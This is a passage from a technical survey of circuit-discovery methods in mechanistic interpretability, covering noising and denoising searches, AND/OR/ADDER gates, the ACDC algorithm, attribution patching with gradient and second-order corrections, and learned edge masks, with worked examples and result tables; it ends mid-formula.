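In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) ask what the gates imply for a search that builds a whole circuit. They define a gate as a receiving component together with the edges into it, and call the additive kind an ADDER gate. They derive two corollaries, assuming that the receiver connects directly to the output.

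Noising and denoising searches can both recover every edge of an ADDER gate. Of the two, only noising can recover every edge of an AND gate, and only denoising can recover every edge of an OR gate.

The smallest circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour as well as possible includes every AND and ADDER edge, but only one edge from each OR gate. Chen and colleagues measure completeness by how much removing the circuit damages the model. The smallest complete circuit by that measure includes every OR and ADDER edge, but only one edge from each AND gate, because breaking one input disables the gate. A small circuit can therefore reproduce the behaviour very well and still leave out most of the edges that would maintain the behaviour if the circuit were removed.

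A search recovers more or fewer edges of the difficult gates depending on its method. Chen and colleagues compared greedy search with two other methods. Greedy search removes edges one at a time, as in Conmy and colleagues' ACDC algorithm. The second method uses gradients to estimate each edge's effect, and the third, mask learning, trains a switch for every edge.

| Search method | OR edges found by noising | AND edges found by denoising |
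|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | One per gate | One per gate |
| Gradient estimates | None | None |
| Learned masks | One per gate | One per gate |

Suppose a greedy noising search reaches an OR gate with inputs A and B. It corrupts A first, and because the output doesn't change, it discards A and leaves it corrupted. Corrupting B then breaks the output, so the search keeps B. If it had started with B, it would have kept A. Learned masks also keep only one edge, because the training rewards small circuits, and the masks' starting values determine which edge survives.

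Gradient estimates score each edge with all the others still in place. Chen and colleagues built a toy transformer to check these predictions. In it, two heads each write 1, and the OR gate computes $1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$, where $x$ is the sum of their outputs and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. This function is flat at the clean value, $x=2$, so both edges score zero. The AND gate, $\text{ReLU}(x-1)$, has a slope of 1 at the clean value but is flat at $x=0$, where denoising starts.

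Chen and colleagues sort edges by gate by comparing the results of the two searches. They label edges found only by noising as AND, edges found only by denoising as OR, and edges found by both as ADDER. The rule is exact only if neither search picks up edges from the gates it can't fully recover. With greedy search, the one OR edge that survives noising also appears in the denoising circuit, so the rule labels it ADDER.

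The sorting also depends on the sizes of the circuits, a problem they call misalignment. If the noising circuit is much larger, it will include additive edges that didn't fit in the denoising circuit, and these will look like AND edges. They tested this by comparing a noising circuit of 100 edges for IOI with denoising circuits of 60 to 140 edges. Errors in the AND group were high when the denoising circuit was much smaller, and errors in the OR group rose when it was much larger. They therefore use circuits of about equal size. But exactly equal sizes would force the AND and OR groups to be equal too, since each group is its circuit minus the shared edges. The comparison then could not show whether a task relies more on AND or on OR.

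The labels predicted what happened when Chen and colleagues removed edges from GPT-2 small on IOI. For AND gates, removing two edges into the same receiver did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one edge did little. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The gates also fit the groups of heads that Wang and colleagues had found. AND gates tended to join heads with different roles, such as a duplicate token head and a previous token head feeding an induction head. OR gates mostly joined heads with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head.

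Their combined method runs both searches and adds the results. The greedy version removes an edge only if the resulting changes in KL divergence from the clean run and from the corrupted run sum to less than a threshold. They tested the method on IOI, choosing a later year, and grammatical agreement, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a circuit found by the combined method damaged the model more than removing one of the same size found by noising alone. The gap was widest for gradient estimates, which miss OR gates entirely under noising.

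They also ran each search with 30 random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of the resulting circuits disagreed. For IOI, the table shows how many more disagreements noising alone produced than the combined method.

| Edges in the circuit | Greedy search | Gradient estimates | Learned masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

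These differences are small. Swapping one edge for another counts as two disagreements, so 127 disagreements correspond to about 64 edges out of 5,000, or 1.3%. For learned masks, the figure is about 5%. Gradient estimates gained the least consistency from the combined method, even though they are the ones that miss OR gates completely, because a search can return the same incomplete circuit every time.

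The combined circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as the noising circuits, except with gradient estimates, where they did clearly better. Denoising circuits did worst. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to show their circuits are superior without a clear gain in faithfulness, and describe the contribution as largely theoretical.

The distinction matters more when the goal is to switch a behaviour off. *CLUE* (2025) uses the framework for unlearning, making a model forget something while keeping its other abilities. To be cautious, it treats ADDER gates as OR gates in the circuit to be forgotten, since disabling an OR gate requires removing every input, and as AND gates in the circuit to be kept, since preserving an AND gate requires keeping every input. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) applies the same framework to models that are changing during post-training.

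### How far "necessary" and "sufficient" can be trusted

The results of noising and denoising depend on the pair of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a two-layer model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the second layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt is a pair of random words, noising shows that the model depends on the head, the neuron and both embeddings. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head's output still leaves "Peace" missing.

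If we corrupt only the first word, "Peace" is present in both prompts, so restoring the head's output brings back "Prize". The head is now sufficient, although the model hasn't changed. Patching the embedding of "Peace" no longer has an effect in either direction, because the embedding is the same in both runs. Heimersheim and Nanda note that small differences between prompts generally make denoising more sensitive and noising less sensitive.

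Restoring the neuron's clean output also restores the head's contribution to it, so the neuron's success in the original experiment doesn't show that it does the task alone. A successful denoising patch may identify only a cross-section of the circuit that all the needed information passes through. In the extreme case, restoring the final residual stream at the last position restores any next-token prediction. Denoising can miss paths in the same way. Denoising the paths from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron is enough to restore "Prize", but a researcher who noises everything else must also leave the path from the head to the neuron clean to preserve "Prize".

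A component can also be sufficient to flip an answer without being necessary for it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves this for a simplified model in which several components add to a score that selects the answer. Suppose the score must change by more than 1 to flip the answer, and each component contributes 0.5. Ablating any one component changes the score by only 0.5, so the answer stays the same. Patching any one component replaces its contribution with one from a prompt with the opposite answer, which may change the score by more than 1 and flip the answer.

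Patching in both directions detects the components of simple AND and OR gates, but it can miss components in larger groups. Suppose three components feed an output that is 1 if at least two of them are active. Noising one component leaves two active, and denoising one activates only one, so neither changes the output. Both scores and the interaction are therefore zero, as they would be for a component with no role. Yet noising any two components breaks the behaviour, and denoising any two restores it. An MLP layer could compute this output with two neurons, as $\text{ReLU}(x-1)-\text{ReLU}(x-2)$, where $x$ is the number of active components.

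It is unclear how often this happens in trained models. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) compares redundant components to two people who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either throw alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one cause at a time would miss both. Mueller recommends patching in both directions, but expects that some redundant causes will be found only by searching over sets of components. He also noted that nobody had yet shown this kind of simultaneous redundancy in a large language model. Components with similar roles usually add to each other's effects, so each has a measurable effect of its own.

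*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) gives an example from models that handle both images and text. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating 21 heads together changed the model's answer on a set of examples, but for 85.5% of those examples, ablating a single head was never enough to change it. Ablating individual heads still reduced the answer's logit lead by 0.2 to 1.7, so counting only changed answers would have missed most of what these heads do. The effect was more concentrated in PaliGemma 3B, where single-head ablations were insufficient for 35.3% of the examples and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

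Testing one component at a time can also make a useless pair look necessary. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a toy circuit that combines its components by XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1. One component holds the right answer, and two others hold identical copies of an irrelevant input, so the copies cancel out. Removing only one copy makes the output wrong, but removing both leaves it right.

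Hadad and colleagues search instead for blocking sets, groups of components whose corruption breaks the behaviour whatever else the circuit keeps. Each input to an AND gate is a blocking set by itself, while blocking an OR gate requires corrupting both inputs. In the two-out-of-three example, any two components form a blocking set. They proved that if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, the smallest faithful circuit is the smallest set that includes at least one member of every blocking set. The cancelling pair violates that condition, but the two-out-of-three example meets it, and the theorem correctly gives a circuit of two components.

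The main obstacle to searching over sets is the amount of computation required. Hadad and colleagues considered blocking sets of up to three components in their experiments on small vision models. In GPT-2 small, the 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and the roughly 32,000 edges form about 512 million pairs.

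## Automatic circuit discovery by removing edges (ACDC)

Testing every set of components takes too much computation, so ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) tests edges one at a time, each only once, and deletes an edge if removing it barely changes the output. Conmy and colleagues designed it to automate the most laborious part of finding circuits by hand.

### The workflow

Conmy and colleagues looked at how earlier studies had found circuits and identified three common steps:

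1. Choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that produces it, and a metric. In the Greater-Than task, for example, GPT-2 small sees "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" and should continue with a number above 17. The metric is the probability of the valid endings minus the probability of the invalid ones. The researcher also needs corrupted prompts, which in this case give no reason to avoid any particular ending.
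2. Define the graph. Its nodes might be heads and MLP layers, or something finer, such as single neurons or a separate copy of each head for every token position.
3. Patch activations, working backwards from the output, to remove as many nodes and edges as possible.

Researchers usually repeat these steps several times with different prompts or a finer graph, then work out what each surviving component does. ACDC automates only the third step. A person still has to choose the prompts and the graph and interpret the result.

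### The algorithm

Let $G$ be the full graph, $H$ the part of it that remains at a given moment, and $\tau$ a threshold that the researcher chooses. To run $H$ on a clean prompt $x$, the program gives every edge in $H$ its usual activation and every deleted edge its activation from the corrupted prompt $x'$. It then averages the KL divergence between the outputs of $G$ and $H$ over all the prompt pairs, which gives $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H)$. The search goes as follows:

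1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and cache the activations. Set $H=G$, so the divergence starts at zero.
2. Sort the nodes from the output back to the input, and take the first node, $v$.
3. For each parent $w$ of $v$, temporarily delete the edge from $w$ to $v$. Call the result $H_{\text{new}}$.
4. Make the deletion permanent if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}})-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H)<\tau$$

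   and otherwise restore the edge.
5. After testing all the parents of $v$, move to the next node. After the last node, return $H$.

Deleted edges stay deleted during later tests, so ACDC measures each edge's effect in a model that it has already partly corrupted. If a node loses all its outgoing edges, it can no longer affect the output, so ACDC deletes its incoming edges too.

Each test needs one forward pass per prompt, because the program has already computed the divergence of the current $H$. A full search of GPT-2 small's 32,923 edges therefore takes about 33,000 passes per prompt, or about 1.6 million for the 50 prompts that Conmy and colleagues used for IOI. In one run they merged each head's query, key and value edges, which cut the graph to about 11,600 edges, and the search finished in 8 minutes on an A100 GPU. Some of the runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges took several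 hours.

The computation ACDC requires grows in proportion to the number of edges, which *SafeSeek* (2026) gives as the reason it is often limited to smaller models. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* that the tests must run in sequence because each decision depends on the earlier deletions. Extra hardware therefore helps less than it would if the tests could run in parallel.

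### A search by hand

Consider an invented model that can output only "John" or "Mary". Heads A and B each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. An MLP layer, C, combines them by OR. The input also has a weak direct edge to the output, carrying a signal $s$ that is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The logit difference is

$$\text{LD}=3C+0.5s$$

which is 3.5 on the clean prompt, giving "John" a probability of 97%. The graph has six edges. With $\tau=0.01$, and B visited before A, the search goes like this:

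| Edge tested | Logit difference without it | KL from full model | Increase | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C → output | 0.5 | 0.356 | 0.356 | Keep |
| Input → output | 3.0 | 0.004 | 0.004 | Delete |
| B → C | 3.0 | 0.004 | 0 | Delete |
| A → C | 0 | 0.561 | 0.557 | Keep |
| Input → B | 3.0 | 0.004 | 0 | Delete |
| Input → A | 0 | 0.561 | 0.557 | Keep |

The search returns a chain of three edges, from the input through A and C to the output. As with any OR gate, if the search had visited A first, it would have kept B instead, and the final divergence would still have been 0.004. The researcher could not tell from either result that the other head exists. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this on a one-layer transformer they built with two redundant heads, where ACDC deleted the first head's edge and kept the second's.

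In their main experiments they visited later layers first and, within each layer, went from higher-numbered heads to lower. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, yet on one task they got better results by going from lower to higher. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, measured the effect of head order on IOI circuits by shuffling the heads within each layer and keeping the threshold at 0.00398. With resample ablation, the circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them, and 608 appeared in at least one. About half of a typical circuit therefore depended on the arbitrary order of the heads. With zero ablation, the circuits averaged 2,195 edges and shared only 302.

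### Small deletions add up

The threshold limits the damage from each deletion but not the total. The divergence starts at zero and changes only when ACDC deletes an edge, so the final divergence is the sum of all the accepted increases. If the search deletes $n$ edges, this guarantees only that

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{final}})<n\tau$$

For a search that deletes 32,000 edges at a threshold of 0.004, the limit is 128, which is far too high to be useful.

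Suppose the model with two possible outputs instead gets its logit difference of 3.5 from 35 identical edges, each adding 0.1. Deleting the first raises the divergence by only about 0.0001. Each further deletion raises it by more as the output moves away from the original, but with $\tau=0.01$ the search still deletes 16 edges before the next increase would exceed the threshold. It keeps the other 19. By then the probability of "John" has fallen from 97% to 87%, and the total divergence is 0.063, six times the threshold. A reader could also wrongly conclude from the returned circuit that the 19 kept edges differ from the 16 deleted ones.

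In real searches, the final divergence exceeds the threshold by much more. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on a small model that completes Python docstrings (the comments that describe a function's arguments). With a threshold of 0.005, it cut 1,377 edges to 258, and the final divergence was 0.33, or 66 times the threshold. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which used ACDC on five Pythia models (a family of open language models), thresholds between 0.00025 and 0.0016 led to final divergences between 0.24 and 0.50. That paper's formula compares the total divergence with $\tau$, which would have kept the total below the threshold, so its searches evidently compared the increase from each removal instead, as in the original algorithm. A researcher who wants a circuit of a given accuracy therefore has to run a new search for each of a range of thresholds and measure the results.

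### The original tests

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on five tasks whose circuits were already known. Researchers had found three of the circuits by hand: IOI and Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, and docstring completion in a four-layer model without MLPs. The other two were in tiny transformers made with Tracr, a tool that compiles a program directly into a model's weights. One reverses a list, and the other computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x".

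They treated the search as a classifier that sorts edges into those inside and outside the circuit. A low threshold keeps most of the correct edges along with many wrong ones, and a high threshold removes more of both. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of correct edges kept against the share of wrong edges kept over a range of thresholds. The area under the curve is 1 for a perfect method and about 0.5 for guessing. They joined the points pessimistically, so a method that produces few distinct circuits can score below 0.5 without being worse than guessing.

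The table gives ACDC's areas. The task metric is the logit difference for IOI and docstrings, the probability difference for Greater-Than, and the squared distance from the right answer for the compiled models, which don't output probabilities.

| Task | KL, corrupted activations | Task metric, corrupted activations | KL, zeros | Task metric, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.906 | 0.929 |
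| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.701 | 0.491 |
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 | 0.447 |
| Compiled: proportion | – | 0.679 | – | 1.000 |
| Compiled: reverse | – | 0.200 | – | 1.000 |

"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" compares ACDC with adapted versions of two older pruning methods, one that trains a mask over the components and one that ranks components by gradients. With KL divergence and corrupted activations, ACDC had the largest area under the ROC curve on all three language tasks. On IOI, it scored 0.869, against 0.823 for the trained mask and 0.789 for the gradient ranking. When logit difference replaced KL divergence, the gradient ranking rose to 0.836 on IOI and ACDC fell to 0.589.

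The best-known result comes from Greater-Than, where ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the hand-found circuit, which has 262 edges in Conmy and colleagues' version. The search therefore recovered only about a quarter of the circuit's edges, though these covered all five of its types of component. This run also used the probability difference, which gave an area of just 0.461 over the full range of thresholds. The result shows that ACDC can find a small and accurate part of a known circuit, but a researcher without a known circuit for comparison wouldn't know which threshold to trust.

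On IOI, a search with a threshold of 0.0575 kept nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found, but missed the negative name movers, which push down the logits of names. When ACDC maximised the logit difference, it missed them at every threshold, as expected, since deleting a component that works against the right answer improves the score. Some circuits from these searches had a logit difference above 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model on the same prompts. KL divergence penalises overconfident circuits, but ACDC using KL divergence still recovered the negative heads only at very low thresholds. At 0.00398, it kept 443 edges, including some from both negative name movers, along with several heads that Wang and colleagues had not described.

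### Hand-found circuits as a standard

Conmy and colleagues concluded that ACDC was not robust. Its results varied greatly with the threshold, the metric and the replacement activations, and it tended to miss whole classes of component. They claimed only that it can automate part of circuit discovery.

They also conceded that the hand-found circuits were "not 100% reliable", since these probably included unnecessary edges and left out important ones. For IOI, Wang and colleagues had described which groups of heads feed which others. Conmy and colleagues turned this description into a list of 1,041 edges by connecting every head in one group to every head in the next and adding all the connections between these heads and the MLP layers. Nobody had tested most of these edges individually, so ACDC may be marked wrong for deleting an edge that never mattered.

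The docstring task gives evidence of this. The researchers who found the docstring circuit had tested it as a set of eight heads with all 464 edges between them. A 98-edge circuit from ACDC came closer to the full model, with a KL divergence of 0.67 instead of 0.83. Its logit difference was 0.32, compared with −0.62 for the eight-head circuit and 0.48 for the full model. Two of the eight heads were irrelevant on these prompts. ACDC also found a head outside the original eight that the same researchers had later added to improve performance. That head would count as an error if ACDC were scored against the original eight.

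The compiled models should have avoided this problem, because their programs are known exactly. Yet ACDC did poorly on them when it replaced deleted edges with corrupted activations, and recovered both circuits perfectly when it used zeros. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* attributes the failure to the circuits used as the correct answer, because even in a compiled model the correct circuit depends on how deleted edges are replaced. In the proportion model, the edge from the input to the attention head carries only the position of each character. Positions are the same in the clean and corrupted prompts, so resampling that edge changes nothing the model uses, and ACDC deletes it. Zeroing the edge destroys the positions, so ACDC keeps it. Conmy and colleagues had counted the edge as part of the correct circuit, which is right only for zero ablation. ACDC and both of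 the older methods scored perfectly when they were compared with the edges that matter under resampling.

### Use in 2026

Gradient methods that estimate the effects of all edges at once have largely replaced ACDC where speed matters, but researchers still use it as a baseline. Tan and colleagues ran it on 16 small transformers trained to contain known circuits. Across all the thresholds tried, ACDC had the highest median area under the ROC curve, 0.979, just ahead of EAP-IG, a leading gradient method, at 0.975. When they allowed each method no more edges than the true circuit has, a median of 71% of ACDC's edges were correct, the highest share of any method. EAP-IG came first on their preferred measure, which compares circuits at ten fixed sizes. The largest of these models had only 1,520 edges, so the results are weak evidence of how the methods compare on a large language model.

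*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses ACDC as its main method, chosen after a comparison with EAP-IG on a copying task. In the Pythia models with more than 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's circuits of the same size kept 2–15%. The paper attributes this gap to EAP-IG ranking edges separately, which can select edges that don't connect into a working path. ACDC tests each edge with the earlier deletions in place, so it has to keep at least one path intact. Extracting 75 circuits and searching for suitable thresholds took about 736 GPU-hours in total, on models with up to 80,581 edges.

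A circuit that stays close to the full model on average can still differ from it on particular kinds of prompt. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested a 402-edge IOI circuit from ACDC, replacing everything outside it with mean activations. The circuit chose the same name as GPT-2 small on 97.3% of the prompts that the model gets right, but on only 11.8% of those the model gets wrong; on the rest of those, the circuit gave the right answer. The hand-found circuit did little better, reproducing 15.2% of the model's errors.

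ACDC's KL divergence doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so in principle the search should preserve errors as well as successes. But GPT-2 small makes an error on fewer than 1% of IOI prompts, so these have little influence on the average. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the search with half the total weight on the errors. Agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

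## Faster searches with gradients and learned masks

ACDC needs about 33,000 forward passes per prompt to search GPT-2 small. Gradient methods can estimate the effect of patching every edge from three passes, though some of the estimates are badly wrong. Mask learning takes much longer than gradient methods, but it trains a switch for every edge at the same time, so it can account for how edges interact.

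### Attribution patching

Suppose a component's activation is $a$ on the clean prompt and $a'$ on the corrupted one, and let $\delta=a'-a$. Write $M(a)$ for the metric as a function of this one activation, with the rest of the model running as usual. Patching changes the metric by

$$\Delta=M(a+\delta)-M(a)$$

which is the earlier score $s_c$ with its sign reversed. Over a short enough distance, a smooth function is close to a straight line, so the first-order Taylor estimate of this change is

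$$\Delta\approx\nabla_a M\cdot\delta$$

The gradient $\nabla_a M$ gives the rate at which the metric changes with each number in the activation. The dot product multiplies each rate by how far the patch moves that number and sums the results. Neel Nanda proposed this estimate in 2023 and called it attribution patching.

It is fast because of backpropagation, the procedure that developers use to train neural networks. One backward pass computes the gradient of the metric with respect to every activation in the model. The program therefore needs one forward pass on each prompt, to get $a$ and $a'$, and one backward pass from the clean run. After that, scoring each component takes only a subtraction and a dot product.

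Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended the estimate to edges and called the result edge attribution patching, or EAP. Patching the edge from sender $u$ to receiver $v$ moves the receiver's input by $x'_u-x_u$, the change in the sender's output. The score is

$$s(u\to v)=(x'_u-x_u)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial(\text{input of }v)}$$

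The gradient is the same whichever sender we patch. GPT-2 small has 157 senders (the embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLP layers) and 445 inputs that read from the stream (a query, key and value for each head, one input for each MLP layer, and the output). Three passes produce a vector for each sender and each input, and each of the roughly 32,000 edge scores is the dot product of a sender's vector and an input's vector. EAP keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

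Syed and colleagues tested EAP on IOI, Greater-Than and docstring completion, using the circuits found by hand as the standard. EAP had the largest area under the ROC curve on two of the tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence had the largest on the third. Yet EAP's scores were poor estimates of the edges' effects. On the docstring model, comparing them with exact patching of every edge gave an $R^2$ of only 0.27, and EAP overestimated effects by a factor of about two. Inaccurate scores can still do well in this test because it only requires the circuit's edges to rank above the others. On IOI, all but six of the edges outside the hand-found circuit scored between −0.25 and 0.25.

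### When the gradient is flat

The straight-line estimate can also miss an effect completely. Suppose $M(a)=a^2$ and the patch moves $a$ from 0 to 2. The true effect is 4, but the gradient, $2a$, is 0 at the starting point. The estimate is therefore $0\times2=0$, and EAP would discard the component.

KL divergence is at its minimum when nothing has been patched, so all its gradients at the clean run are zero. Syed and colleagues therefore had to use other metrics, such as the logit difference. Gradient estimates fail for the same reason on the saturated OR gates described earlier.

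One repair is to take gradients at several points along the path from $a$ to $a'$ and average them. This method, called integrated gradients, rests on an exact identity:

$$\Delta=\delta\cdot\int_0^1\nabla M(a+t\delta)\,dt$$

In the example, the gradient rises steadily from 0 to 4 along the path. Its average is 2, and $2\times2$ gives the correct answer of 4. A program can only sample a few points, so it approximates the integral.

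Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined the two ideas as EAP-IG. In its usual form, the method blends the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts in several proportions, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients at each receiver. Each backward pass still covers every edge, so five blends take about five times as much compute as EAP. Most of the gradients come from points away from the clean run, so EAP-IG can also use KL divergence. However, blending the prompts changes every component at once, so the average is still an approximation for a single edge, no matter how many blends the researcher uses.

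A different repair adds the next term of the Taylor series:

$$\Delta\approx\nabla_a M\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. For $a^2$ the second derivative is 2, so the estimate is $0+\tfrac12\times2\times2^2=4$, which is exact only because the function is quadratic. For $M(a)=a^3$, both terms are zero at the starting point, so the estimate is 0, but the true effect is 8. Splitting the patch into several smaller steps and recomputing both terms at each step recovers most of that effect.

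| Method | $a^2$, from 0 to 2 | $a^3$, from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | 4 | 8 |
| First-order estimate | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, five points | 3.2 | 5.76 |
| Second-order estimate, one step | 4 | 0 |
| Second-order estimate, five steps | 4 | 7.68 |

The integrated-gradients row uses the grid from the EAP-IG formula in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026). This grid includes the clean end of the path but not the corrupted end. The toolkit also offers EAP-GP, which replaces the straight path with one that adapts to the model's gradients and takes about twice as much compute as EAP-IG.

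### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, used the second-order term to find out why attribution patching fails. The nonlinearity behind the error could be in the patched component, such as a neuron's activation function, or in the layers after it. They compared the curvature of each neuron's activation function with the curvature of the metric through the whole network. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. They conclude that most of the error comes from how the later layers respond to the patch.

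This is convincing for attention heads, because a head's output passes through no activation function of its own. The evidence is weaker for neurons. The local correction, as the paper writes it, is $\tfrac12f''(z)\delta^2$, where $f$ is the activation function and $z$ its input. This leaves out how strongly the neuron's output affects the metric, so it would have the wrong scale even if all the curvature were local. The full second-order correction also removed 56–67% of the error for patches before the activation function, but only 2–7% for patches after it. If most of the curvature lay further downstream, we would expect a larger gain in the second case.

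AtP*, which János Kramár and colleagues published in 2024, is an earlier attempt to fix two failures of attribution patching. When an attention weight is already close to 0 or 1, its gradient is nearly zero, so AtP* recomputes the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key. When a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, a small error in either can hide both, so AtP* repeats the backward pass, each time removing the gradient through one layer. Zhang and Wang class AtP* among the local fixes, which miss most of the downstream response.

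They also propose a reliability score that compares the second-order term with the first-order estimate:

$$\tilde R=\frac{|\delta^\top H\delta|}{2\,|\nabla_a M\cdot\delta|}$$

If the output is $a^2$ and we patch $a$ from 1 to 2, the first-order estimate is 2 and the second-order term is 1, so the score is 0.5. The true effect is 3, so the estimate is off by 1, half its own size. When the first-order estimate is zero, as when $a$ is patched from 0 to 2, the score is treated as infinite.

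They tested the score on 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. A threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates with a relative error above 50%, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those flags were correct. The score worked much better when they excluded the quarter of components with the smallest effects, with an area under the ROC curve above 0.97 in every model they evaluated.

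The program can correct an estimate using the product $H\delta$, without computing the whole Hessian, which would be enormous. To get this product, it computes the gradient, takes the dot product with $\delta$, and differentiates the result, which requires one extra backward pass. The table shows the error before and after a five-step version of the correction, as a percentage of the range of true effects. It covers the five heads or other components with the largest true effects.

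| Model | IOI | Greater-Than | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (124M) | 18.1 → 3.0 | 44.1 → 23.3 | – |
| Pythia (410M) | 22.3 → 18.0 | 35.7 → 21.5 | 68.7 → 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | 14.8 → 2.9 | – | 41.6 → 32.1 |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 16.5 → 6.6 | 7.4 → 0.6 (one step) | 51.7 → 40.7 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 19.8 → 3.5 | 19.5 → 6.5 | 53.2 → 48.7 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | – | – | 60.8 → 56.9 |

The gains depend more on the task than on the size of the model. On IOI, the correction removed 60–84% of the error in four of the five models, including the largest. On factual recall, it removed 6–23%, and the remaining errors were large. In Pythia-410M on IOI, a single step raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5% because the patch moved the activations too far for a quadratic approximation to be accurate. With five steps, the error was 18.0%.

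A better estimate can change which heads a researcher includes. In GPT-2 small, head 4.11, one of the previous token heads in the IOI circuit, ranks 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moves it up to 12th. Attribution patching's top 20 therefore includes every head in exact patching's top 20 except 4.11, and the corrected version's top 20 includes them all.

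The main objection to this correction is the amount of compute it needs. Attribution patching scores every component from one backward pass, but the correction needs a separate Hessian-vector product for each component because each has its own $\delta$. Exact patching of the same component takes one forward pass, which normally needs less compute than a backward pass, and leaves no error to correct. The reliability score uses the same second-order term as the one-step correction, so flagging unreliable components saves work only if the researcher plans to fix them with a more compute-intensive method. Zhang and Wang compare their method mainly with other gradient methods. By their figures for the largest models, running integrated gradients separately for each head takes about 25 GPU-days per task, while the one-step correction takes 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours.

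### Learning a mask

Gradient scores treat each edge separately. Mask learning instead searches for a set of edges that works as a whole. Each edge $e$ gets a number $m_e$ between 0 and 1, and the receiver gets the blend

$$m_e\,x_u+(1-m_e)\,x'_u$$

so a mask of 1 leaves the edge clean and a mask of 0 patches it. The model's weights stay fixed, and gradient descent adjusts only the masks, typically to minimise

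$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{full model}\,\|\,\text{masked model})+\lambda\sum_e m_e$$

The first term rewards matching the full model, and the second rewards small circuits. A larger $\lambda$ gives a smaller circuit. In 2021, Steven Cao and colleagues introduced subnetwork probing, which learns masks of this kind over a model's weights. Conmy and colleagues adapted it to mask components so that they could compare it with ACDC.

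An edge is either in a circuit or not, so the masks must end up binary. A common solution is the hard concrete distribution. At each training step, the program adds random noise to a learned score, squashes the result into a range slightly wider than 0 to 1, and then clips it to between 0 and 1. Many masks then come out as exactly 0 or 1, while those in between still provide a gradient. After training, the researcher keeps the edges above a cutoff. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) uses a similar distribution, the Gumbel-sigmoid, to find circuits in speech models. An extra term in its loss pushes the rest of the model towards random guessing, so that little of the behaviour remains outside the circuit.

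*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that applies masks to the edges of the graph and trains them towards a chosen circuit size. Each receiver needs its own masked combination of the upstream outputs, so the program has to store those outputs separately, which takes extra memory. Bhaskar and colleagues split the training across several GPUs to apply the method to CodeLlama-13B, which is about 100 times the size of GPT-2 small. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) avoids the large number of edges by masking nodes at several levels, from whole transformer blocks down to single neurons.

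A mask trained for one circuit size says little about other sizes, so comparing sizes usually means training again. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, get circuits of every size from one run. Each component has a learned score $s_i$, and at each step the program draws a random budget $k$ and sets the masks to

$$m_i=\sigma(s_i+c_k)$$

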